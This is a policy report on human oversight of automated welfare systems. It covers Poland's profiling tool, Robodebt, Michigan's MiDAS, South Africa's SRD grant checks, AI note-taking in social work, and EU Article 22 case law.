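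The national audit office also found that in most of the job offices it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and offices stopped assigning profiles that June.

The ministry kept the questionnaire, however. According to Flaszyńska, caseworkers may now use it if they find it helpful. They can type in free answers and no longer have to calculate a score, although the formula behind the two scales stayed the same. In effect, Poland changed the tool from a default to an advisory one. This required changing the law as well as the screen, because the law had tied each profile to a list of permitted help. Once parliament removed that link, caseworkers could offer any service without first overruling a computer.

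### Four kinds of conditions

Research on human oversight has concentrated on the mental habits that make people rely too much on machines. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that it has neglected the workplace. Her framework draws on the Polish case and names four types of factors that shape whether front-line staff can oversee a system. Each has a plausible counterpart in the job offices:

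| Type of factor | Counterpart in Poland |
|---|---|
| Policy | The law tied each profile to a fixed list of help, and only a changed profile needed a justification |
| Organisation | Managers differed in how they treated overrides, and bonuses favoured easy clients |
| Professionalism | Caseworkers differed in how far they felt responsible for the decision |
| Technology | The software hid the points and accepted only listed answers |

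Evidence from one country's system can't show which of the four matters most, but the framework still explains why a single remedy so often disappoints. Training on the limits of algorithms would have done little for a Polish caseworker whose manager discouraged overrides. Even a supportive manager could not have told her how the system added up the points.

It also suggests that agencies should look at what caseworkers do before the tool produces its result, as well as afterwards. In the German unemployment benefit system, caseworkers have most of their influence at that earlier stage.

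### Judgement before the calculation in Germany

Germany's Federal Employment Agency introduced ALLEGRO in 2014 to replace an expensive and error-prone system. It calculates means-tested benefits for unemployed people by fixed rules and makes no predictions. Currie and Stewart, in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, describe how it worked in 2019. The caseworker entered the facts, the software calculated the benefit, and the caseworker verified the result, sometimes with a second colleague. Other software then compiled a notice of up to 50 pages and paid the money. An agency official told them there was "no end-to-end automation", then added "for now".

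Much of the caseworker's judgement went into establishing the facts. A claimant could keep her flat if it was of an "appropriate" size and value, but otherwise had to sell it and live on the proceeds before receiving benefit. If she shared the flat with a man, the caseworker had to find out whether he was a lodger or a partner, since a partner's income would reduce her benefit. ALLEGRO then calculated the amount. Checking that calculation is worthwhile but gives the caseworker little extra control, because the caseworker has already made the decision that matters most to the claimant.

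This seems a better division of labour than the Polish one. ALLEGRO left caseworkers to interpret the vague legal terms, whereas the Polish questionnaire converted such terms into points and caseworkers were then asked to object to the total. But the German arrangement protects claimants only if caseworkers use their judgement well. The two benefit recipients whom Well and colleagues interviewed described missing documents and pressure not to apply for help they were entitled to, neither of which was caused by automation.

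The evidence is thin, because the study draws on about 30 documents and six interviews, only one of them with an employee of a local job centre. The agency refused access to its developers. Well and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses and did not measure how often the final check caught a mistake.

### A final say that nobody measures

A Dutch city has kept no such count either. Its caseworkers use Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and recommends a decision. In its public register of algorithms, the city emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) compares the register with the city's internal assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment included a question about how the city measured Avola's errors, and the answer was that errors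 occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

Without that number, the city can't tell whether a caseworker who always agrees with Avola is right to do so or is passing on its mistakes.

A member of a civil society group was also concerned that caseworkers who depart from Avola may have to write a report, which quality staff then check, and that they may be short of time. If only disagreement triggers a check, wrongly accepting a result is less risky for a caseworker than rightly rejecting it. The Polish rule on justifications had the same bias. An agency could correct this bias by having quality staff also check a random sample of accepted results.

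De Troya and colleagues also imagine a failure that begins with outdated records. For example, a register might still list an adult son who moved out months ago. Avola would then apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker may trust the result because the program "implements the law", and nothing on her screen would look wrong. The case is hypothetical, and none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker, so it doesn't show how often this office fails in this way.

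### Do officials defer to machines?

Neither the Polish nor the Dutch account establishes how much of the problem comes from how caseworkers think. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made hypothetical decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If participants followed the algorithm more often than the expert despite the contradictory evidence, that would be automation bias.

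The researchers also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They varied whether the teacher with the poor prediction came from an ethnic minority.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert |
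| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but untested. The civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or may have known which answer looked better.

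The results count against the idea that officials trust computers more than human experts. They don't show that officials review well, because people can rely too much on both equally. The participants also had no other cases waiting, no manager and no justification to write. If special trust in computers doesn't explain why Polish caseworkers so rarely objected, the conditions Sztandar-Sztanderska describes become a more likely explanation.

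*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a related experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers trusted and followed a computer's recommendation when it agreed with their own first judgement. Explaining the recommendation did not change their trust. This suggests another weakness in human review, because such officers would reject some of a tool's bad advice but also good advice that could have corrected them. The experiment used a mock policing system, so benefits officers may behave differently.

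### When software writes the record

In all these cases, the caseworker could at least see a recommendation and disagree with it. Language models that transcribe visits, summarise files and draft assessments often make no recommendation. The social worker formally decides everything, but she may base her decisions on a record she didn't write.

These tools have spread quickly in Britain, where dozens of councils now use them to record conversations and draft notes. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils in England and Scotland. Many said the tools saved them a lot of time and let them pay attention to the person instead of the keyboard. They also described errors, including a summary indicating that a client had thought about suicide, although the client had said nothing of the kind. Some social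 workers checked their drafts much more carefully than others.

Someone who was in the room is likely to notice an invented remark about suicide, but omissions and shifts in tone are harder to notice. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics measured them in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the real case notes of 617 people who received adult social care from a London council, made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both, which produced 29,616 pairs of summaries. Because the two versions differed only in gender, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

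Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's. Given the same notes, it might stress a man's poor mobility and complex medical history but present a woman as managing well despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference of this kind. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

A social worker could not have found the problem by checking one summary at a time. She would see only the woman's version, and each sentence in it might be true. If Mrs Novak's summary said that she "manages well with family support", her caseworker could read it, agree with every word and approve nine hours. The agency or the developer has to compare many summaries to notice the pattern.

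*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, a Canadian study, found a different limit when a model read case notes instead of writing them. University researchers and staff of a large child welfare agency used a language model to track whether families already receiving help were meeting the goals in their service plans, because the agency worried that some cases stayed open longer than necessary. The researchers labelled a set of notes by hand and compared the model's answers with their own. The model could flag signs of progress or delay, but it missed developments that took a social worker's training to recognise, and those were the cases in which practitioners most wanted help. An overworked caseworker who reads only the notes that a model flags would therefore tend to miss the cases that most need her judgement.

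### What the saved time leaves out

Agencies buy drafting tools mainly to save time, but many of the figures for time saved are users' own estimates. In a British government trial in late 2024, some 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial did not time them, and few of them did work similar to home visits.

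The time saved also depends on how the social worker checks the draft. Suppose a visit lasts 90 minutes and she normally needs an hour to write it up. Reading a draft and correcting it from memory takes her 15 minutes, which saves 45. Listening to the whole recording to make sure nothing is missing would take at least 90 minutes, so she would spend at least half an hour more than if she wrote the notes herself. She saves a lot of time only if she relies mostly on her memory. That may work well an hour after the visit, but less well on Friday for a Monday visit, and not at all for a colleague who takes over the case.

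Writing the notes also helped social workers think through a case. A social worker writing up Mrs Novak's situation may realise that she never asked who would cook after the daughter left. Reading a fluent AI draft doesn't prompt her to notice the gap. But tired social workers forget things and write hasty notes, so a fair test would compare AI drafts with ordinary notes, not perfect ones.

None of these studies measures how many errors remain after the social worker's check, or how often those errors change the help a person gets. Researchers could compare a sample of recordings with the final records, for visits written up with and without the tool, and then follow the cases to see whether the decisions differed. Until then, a council can say how much time its staff believe they save, but not whether the tool makes the records better or worse.

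### Whether training, design and time are enough

Defenders of human review can reply that all of this describes bad review, and that caseworkers with training, a better screen and enough time will be able to use the power they formally have. European regulators take roughly this position. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, covers whether an organisation has competent, trained users, keeps logs and investigates the causes of failures, and whether staff have the authority to override or suspend the system.

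The reply is partly right. Polish offices using the same software under the same law overrode it at very different rates, so local conditions clearly matter, and managers can change many of them. But a higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the Polish figures don't show which offices made the better changes.

Training helps most with errors that a caseworker can recognise. It can teach her that a drafting tool invents remarks or that a register may be months out of date, but it can't show her a bias that appears only across thousands of summaries. AUTO-WELF found that caseworkers must regularly adapt their work to new systems while their organisations' demands also change, so training has to be repeated.

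Explanations on the screen can even mislead. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, spent more than 100 hours observing an English service that used a model to help prevent falls among older people. People there tried to work out which services to offer from the factors that had contributed most to a prediction. But some factors that predict a fall, such as age, are not things a service can change, so the explanation gave people the wrong idea about what to do even though it described the model accurately.

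Other design changes seem more promising because they give the caseworker something to check the output against. A drafting tool could link each sentence of a summary to the moment in the recording that supports it, so that she could verify a doubtful claim in seconds. This would catch invented claims but not omissions. To catch omissions, she could write down the three or four most important facts straight after the visit, before she opens the draft. If "daughter moving abroad" is on her list but missing from the summary, she will probably notice. The list takes two minutes, though somebody should test whether caseworkers still write it carefully after a hundred visits.

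Caseworkers need more time to do any of this, whether phoning a client or replaying a recording. But time alone would not have given Polish caseworkers the formula, or allowed them to combine help from two profiles. Time is also the condition an agency is most likely to withdraw. Reinmund and colleagues list additional labour among the common problems with such tools, because staff have to collect and enter data that nobody needed before. If a council buys a drafting tool to save 45 minutes per visit and then fills that time with more visits, its social workers will have no time left to check the drafts.

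## What happens when no person decides, and whether appeals repair it

Caseworkers often lack the time or information to check a result before it takes effect. An agency might therefore drop the check, let the software decide and correct mistakes when people complain. This has some logic, because a claimant knows her own earnings better than any official does and may be the first to see that a figure is wrong. But she has to hear about the decision, be able to prove the mistake and manage without the money in the meantime. Australia, Michigan and South Africa all relied on complaints to correct mistakes, and all three ended up in court.

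### Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they get. The tax office has a record of their earnings over the year. In 2016 the federal government began a nationwide scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, that compared the two records. If the records didn't match, the government sent the person a letter telling them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or no longer had their payslips, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had reported, often the whole year, and recalculated their benefit.

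Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. She has earned A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

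| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging assigns half of her wages to months when she had no job. Averaging works for people whose income hardly changes, but many people claim unemployment benefit because their income has just changed.

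Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves and could ask employers for payslips. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to prove what they had earned years earlier.

The scheme demanded money from more than 400,000 people. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on Australian social services, calls it a A$1.8 billion catastrophe and reports that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the debts. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled against the department because an average couldn't prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings. First-level decisions stayed private, while an appeal could have produced a published ruling, so by not appealing, the department could go on averaging other people's income. The chapter says the government "gamed" this form of review.

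The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. Refunds and a class action settlement followed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but that the proposal put to cabinet left this out.

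### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that compared people's claims with their employers' records. When the two conflicted, the software sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software could record fraud by default. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a $1,000 overpayment became a $5,000 debt.

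Fraud requires intent, which an investigator would normally have to judge, but MiDAS removed the investigator. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that roughly 40,000 people were falsely accused and describes the right to appeal as practically inaccessible.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. In a first batch of about 22,000 that the software had made alone, 93% were wrong. By the end of the review in 2017, the agency had reversed 85% of some 40,000 fully automated findings and 44% of some 22,600 that involved an employee. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the employees helped.

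The fully automated findings ended in 2015. A lawsuit led to a settlement in 2017, and the legislature changed the law that year. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, which would be $500 each if divided equally among 40,000 people. The state had meanwhile taken money from people's wages and tax refunds.

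### Bank deposits in South Africa

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people whose monthly income is R624 or less. Since April 2022 applicants have had to apply online, whereas people applying for other grants can get help from staff at an office. Software looks each applicant up in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks how much money has come into their bank account.

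A woman with no income might receive R700 from her brother to buy school uniforms for his children. The bank check counts this as income, so she doesn't get the grant. Under the 2022 rules, her appeal can't include evidence she didn't give when she applied, and the application form has no place to upload any. Her appeal is therefore decided on the same R700, without an explanation of what it was for.

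Nobody has measured how often this happens. The two organisations that sued the government cited a 2021 estimate that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. The researchers inferred that figure from the age of the employment data, without examining actual refusals. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, at the appeal hearing, the organisations cited a 33% error rate in the databases and said that 99% of appeals failed. That failure rate might be reassuring if the tribunal had looked at new evidence, but if it only repeats the first check, it will nearly always reach the same result.

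In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, so a single gift doesn't count. He struck down the database and bank checks, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that its appeals were too narrow. He also found the grant and the income limit unlawfully low. But he accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, and he saw nothing wrong with asking applicants about gifts and other support.

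The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Treasury told the Supreme Court of Appeal that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). One judge questioned an online-only process for applicants too poor to own a phone. On 25 November the court had not ruled (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people were receiving the grant. People whom the checks wrongly excluded are still waiting for a final answer more than four and a half years after the 2022 rules took effect.

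### Which mistakes came from the software

A clerk who averaged the shop worker's income with a calculator would also have arrived at a debt of A$5,850. In all three cases, a policy that people had chosen was partly at fault, and a person who applied it faithfully would have made the same mistake.

| | Fault in the policy | What automation added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An average counted as proof of a debt | Far more letters than officers could have handled, with nobody looking for payslips first |
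| MiDAS | A mismatch or a missing reply counted as fraud | No investigator had to judge the person's intent |
| South African grant | Any deposit counted as income, and appeals excluded new evidence | The bank check couldn't tell what a deposit was for |

The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Adding a clerk to the South African bank check would achieve little if she also had to count every deposit as income. If the agency kept the software but adopted the judge's definition of income, it would still need to find out what each deposit was for. It could ask the applicant through an official or on the form.

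People can also easily blame automation for too much. *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a drastic fall in successful applications to the digital process that began in April 2022. Gaffley's organisation took part in the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside body that advises the judges, and argued that automation without safeguards can do harm. Approvals did fall from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. But applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the vetting approved about the same share in both months, 69%. Applications may have fallen because people could now apply only online, or because the same rules had cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Gaffley says automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

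Automation did make the bad policies much more harmful. If Australia's officers had kept handling 20,000 mismatches a year, the unlawful formula would have reached far fewer people before somebody challenged it. Officers who talk to claimants may also notice that a rule is producing nonsensical results. Colleen Taylor, an Australian compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that Robodebt was creating false debts. They kept the scheme going, so noticing a mistake helps only if somebody is willing to act on it.

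Sweden matched similar records without the same result. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, case officers in Sweden's student aid programme explained changes in yearly income to the people concerned and let them correct wrong information immediately.

### What automation does well

The South African grant also shows why governments want these systems. The government set it up within months of the start of the pandemic, and it reached more than 16 million people in its early stages. Neither side in the court case disputed this. An agency could hardly have done the same during a lockdown if it had to interview each applicant in an office.

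Automation can also keep people on a benefit and speed up decisions. California's Medicaid programme lost far more members at renewal once it could renew fewer of them automatically, and Trelleborg's software often answered applicants almost immediately.

Software also applies a simple rule the same way to every claimant. *The Automated Welfare State* credits early benefit software in Australia with preventing some of the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff, though it gives no error rates. The evidence is much better for speed and reach than for accuracy.

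Most of these benefits come from paying people. A mistaken payment under the South African grant costs the state R370 a month, but a mistaken refusal can take away most of the money a person has for food. So the success of automated payments is a poor argument for automating refusals, debts and accusations of fraud.

### Whether systems drift from support to control

Dedyaev argues that welfare software tends to become more punitive over time. Agencies can easily count fraud cases and money saved, and can use the totals to defend their budgets. Evictions or hungry weeks that never happened are much harder to count. In what Dedyaev calls a ratchet, ordinary political pressure therefore pushes a system from supporting people towards controlling them, and it takes a court, a legislature or a scandal to push it back.

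Dedyaev tells the two apart by asking who pays when the software wrongly flags somebody. In Los Angeles County, a model predicts who may become homeless so that staff can offer help. If it flags the wrong person, the county spends money on someone who didn't need help, whereas MiDAS's mistakes left innocent people with a bill.

The article uses 52 documents to follow six American systems at two or three points in time. The best evidence for the role of easily counted results comes from New York's labour department, which said it had prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud but couldn't document the figure when state auditors asked for proof. South Africa also fits, since the Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell.

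Six cases can't establish the article's claim that drift is routine. By the article's own account, only three of the systems moved towards control: those in New York and Michigan, and a Medicaid programme in Illinois. The Los Angeles system, the Allegheny tool and a programme for young people leaving foster care in Washington state did not. Dedyaev chose each case for its use in testing the theory, so the sample doesn't show how common drift is among welfare systems generally. One person did all the coding, and Dedyaev acknowledges that quiet changes leave fewer documents than public fights do.

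Michigan is a weaker example than it first appears. MiDAS, a fraud detection system, began accusing people automatically in the year it launched, which looks more like bad design than gradual drift. The article says it took nine years to turn the system off, but its own timeline shows the automated findings ending in 2015. The article also wrongly describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic.

Reversal can also be fairly quick. After South Africa lowered the grant's income limit to R350 in April 2022, the civil society group Black Sash went to court in June, and by August the government had agreed to raise the limit to R624. The change still required a lawsuit, as Dedyaev would predict, but it didn't take nine years.

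The more useful part of the argument concerns who bears the consequences of a mistake, which an agency can work out before it buys anything. In Los Angeles, the software cannot punish anyone, and Dedyaev thinks this is one reason the system has not drifted.

### How much appeals can repair

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, multiplied by the share of them who win. Both shares have to be high for appeals to do much good, and the first rarely is. By about 2019, people had appealed roughly 10% of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, and about half of those appeals had succeeded. Officials made those decisions, so low appeal rates also occur without automation. In Australian aged care, fewer than 1% of the people assessed under the binding tool asked for a review in its first seven months,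 assuming assessors kept up their earlier pace.

Most people who don't appeal presumably have no reason to, but others don't understand the letter, are too ill or ashamed to fight, or can't imagine winning. *The Automated Welfare State* points out that tribunals help only people with the social connections or resources to pursue a complaint. Appeals are therefore likely to miss the people who most need the money.

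In a hypothetical program, software issues 20,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 80 mistakes and leaves 920. A caseworker who checked every refusal before it was issued and noticed only one mistake in ten would correct 100, but she would have to read 20,000 files, while the appeals required 100 hearings. Appeals therefore take less work per corrected mistake, but they leave most mistakes uncorrected.

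Appeals could do much more good if an agency used each successful one to look for similar cases. If most of the 80 people who won had a single gift in their bank account, the agency could search the other refusals for single gifts and reopen those files without waiting for complaints. Australia's department instead dropped the debts that tribunals had rejected but kept issuing new ones on the same basis.

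In some programmes, human review after a decision can therefore replace human review before it. This works best when the decision does little harm while the claimant waits, for instance because the agency keeps paying her or suspends the debt. She also needs to be able to bring new evidence to someone who can question the rule as well as the arithmetic. A late top-up payment could meet these conditions. An accusation of fraud or the refusal of somebody's only income seldom will, so the case for human review beforehand is strong in those cases, provided that the reviewer can do more than apply the same bad rule.

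### How fair the process seems

People also care whether a person was involved, even if the result is the same. In a Delft University of Technology study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out property to tourists, then showed 223 online participants a scenario in which a city searches for illegal holiday lets. In one version, software screened the reports and a civil servant decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the software's result triggered the warning.

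Participants rated a civil servant using software as more able and benevolent than software alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest tended to find the process fairer. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities made no clear difference to how honest participants thought the decision-maker was.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and Yurrita and colleagues note that the person's role differed between them. In two, the person supervised the software, either by overseeing every decision, which is close to confirming each result, or by handling only the cases where the software was unsure. Neither arrangement seemed significantly fairer to participants than full automation. In a third, by Nagtegaal, the software advised and the person decided. Participants could find this fairer than the alternatives for simple tasks, but for complex tasks they did so only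 if they saw the options side by side.

This suggests that people view an agency more favorably when a person makes the decision with the software's advice than when a person oversees the software. The evidence is tentative because the experiments were separate and used different tasks, so something other than the person's role may explain the results.

The chance to challenge a decision may matter more than human oversight. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment in which volunteers read about holiday lets. The procedure seemed fairer to them when they could challenge the decision, while human oversight had no detectable effect. But when the Max Planck researchers asked benefit recipients, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. People who have been through a benefits appeal may expect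 less from one than the volunteers did.

None of these ratings measures whether the decisions were right. An agency could make its process look fairer by adding an official who hardly ever changes a result, but the people it wrongly refused would be no better off.

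## What the law requires of human involvement

An official who hardly ever changes the software's result also creates a problem for legislators. Many countries have stricter rules for decisions that software makes alone, so someone has to establish whether the official really took part. The European Union generally bans such decisions, and its courts and regulators have had to work out what "alone" means.

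### The European ban

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that change their legal position or affect them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated this right as a ban, so an agency that breaks it acts unlawfully even if the claimant never objects.

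Article 22 doesn't mention AI. It covers Dutch child benefit, which runs on fixed rules, as well as statistical models.

Three exceptions allow software to decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. Welfare agencies nearly always need such a law, because they rarely have contracts with claimants, and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent.

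Article 22 expressly gives people in the contract and consent cases the right to state their view, contest the decision and have a person step in. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must offer at least the same rights. But these rights help only after the software has decided, so Mrs Novak would have to manage on nine hours of care while she contested the decision, unless national law suspended it.

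Decisions based on health data also need the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so software that sets hours of home care is harder to justify than software that checks income against a limit. According to the regulation's preamble, solely automated decisions should not concern children. Courts use the preamble as guidance but are not bound by it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments seem less willing to make this change, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where they negotiate, appears to leave it out. Unless the EU adopts an amendment, the ban still applies as the court has interpreted it.

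### When the score is already the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its methods only in broad terms and kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

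The court disagreed. German judges had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection. The bank would have a duty to explain the score without knowing how it worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no such duty.

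The result depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved, as the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A risk score that is lawful advice in one office could therefore be a banned decision in another where caseworkers always follow it.

Supervisors at Allegheny's hotline overrode about a quarter of the score's high-risk defaults in the early years, so a European hotline with a similar score and override rate would fall well short of following the defaults in "almost all cases". Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of jobseekers' profiles, so Poland would have struggled to present the profiles as mere advice, though it could have argued that a national law authorised them.

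The court set no percentage, and its test depends on how often people follow a score, not on whether they are right to. A very accurate tool may therefore fall under the ban because caseworkers agree with it for good reasons, while a poor tool that they often ignore does not. An agency could even avoid the ban by having staff reject a few results at random, which would make its decisions worse.

### A score for Austrian jobseekers

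Austria's courts have applied the test to a public agency. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court, concerns a model called AMAS that the employment service developed to estimate jobseekers' prospects. Advisers were to use AMAS in every case from January 2021, but the data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, partly because it saw no legal basis for it.

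Unlike SCHUFA, the employment service both produced the score and made the decisions. The court still applied the same reasoning. As the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) later restated it, a score is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what happens next and so seriously affects the person. A lower court had to examine whether AMAS would guide the advisers this way. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court found no breach in September 2025, because the advisers kept full authority to decide.

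The employment service gained little from winning the legal battle. It had already had to delete the data, so the project has ended permanently, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

The ruling suggests that an agency can keep a score outside the ban by leaving the decision to its caseworkers. But the authority had stopped AMAS before its national launch, so no court could count how often advisers across the country followed its scores. In the SCHUFA case, the banks' behaviour was decisive. If AMAS had gone into use and advisers had accepted nearly every score, a later court could well have ruled the other way.

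### What Dutch regulators expect of the official

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone further than most in explaining what a person must do. Its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) answers a question from the Dutch government about software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for checking. The authority gave legal advice and did not investigate whether any agency had broken the law.

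It reads "decision" broadly, as any choice by a system that has consequences for somebody, but the ban applies only if those consequences are serious enough. Having to answer a few more questions about a claim normally isn't serious enough. An unannounced home visit is serious enough if it happens only because software picked the household, and so is a risk label that the agency automatically stores or shares for other uses. By this standard, a visit from a child protection investigator would surely count.

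A person must then step in after the software has chosen and before the choice affects anyone. She must know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the final decision. If the software alone determines who gets a home visit and the official doesn't know exactly how it selects people, the authority still regards the decision as fully automated. Allegheny's screeners often overrode the tool, but many didn't know which data went into the score, so a Dutch agency in the same position might fail this test.

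It is harder to judge whether a decision is fully automated when the tool's result is binding. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that a decision isn't fully automated if a person plays a meaningful part before the software produces its result. German benefits officers, who decide whether a flat is "appropriate" before the software runs its calculation, probably meet this condition. The authority also expects the person to be able to prevent or alter the consequences, so recording whether Mrs Novak can cook probably isn't enough if the assessor can't change the resulting hours.

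Dutch law lets agencies automate decisions that involve no profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Software that picks out claims above €10,000 is profiling if it does so because large claims often contain mistakes, but not if it does so because the law sets a different rate above that amount. The law leaves each agency to provide its own safeguards for automated decisions without profiling. The authority considers that provision invalid under EU law because an agency can't be bound by protections it writes for itself. It thinks the general law on administrative decisions can usually provide the missing safeguards if the agency applies it properly.

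That general law limits which cases software may decide alone. An agency normally has to hear a person before making certain decisions against her, but it may skip this for financial decisions if an objection could later undo all the harm. The authority concludes that the software must detect cases where an objection could not. If someone suddenly has to pay a large sum at short notice and might have to sell her home to do so, the system should pass the case to an official and let her respond before the decision is made. A rule like this would have sent many of Robodebt's demands to an official.

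On this reading, triage can be lawful even when it relies on a profile. If the software finds nothing suspicious in a tax return, it can issue the bill from the figures the taxpayer declared, because the profile affected only whether somebody checked the return, not the amount of tax. The same reasoning probably supports software that grants exactly what a claimant asked for, but it gives much less support to software that uses a prediction to cut the amount.

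For risk selection without a special law, the agency must also check for discrimination before it starts and periodically afterwards. It must tell people why it selected them, though it may withhold details that would help fraudsters. The agency may not use a rule whose criteria nobody can examine, such as the weights in some neural networks, because a person couldn't challenge it in court. In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) followed up with a letter asking the tax authority to test its own selection tools.

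### From a legal phrase to working conditions

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for agencies and companies. The draft covers the people, the technology, the process and the organisation around them. The authority issued the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

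The reviewer should be able to consider facts the software lacks, correct its data and, where necessary, contact the person concerned. If she can't, her review may not count in law. On this view, Mrs Novak's reviewer would need to be free to consider the daughter's move.

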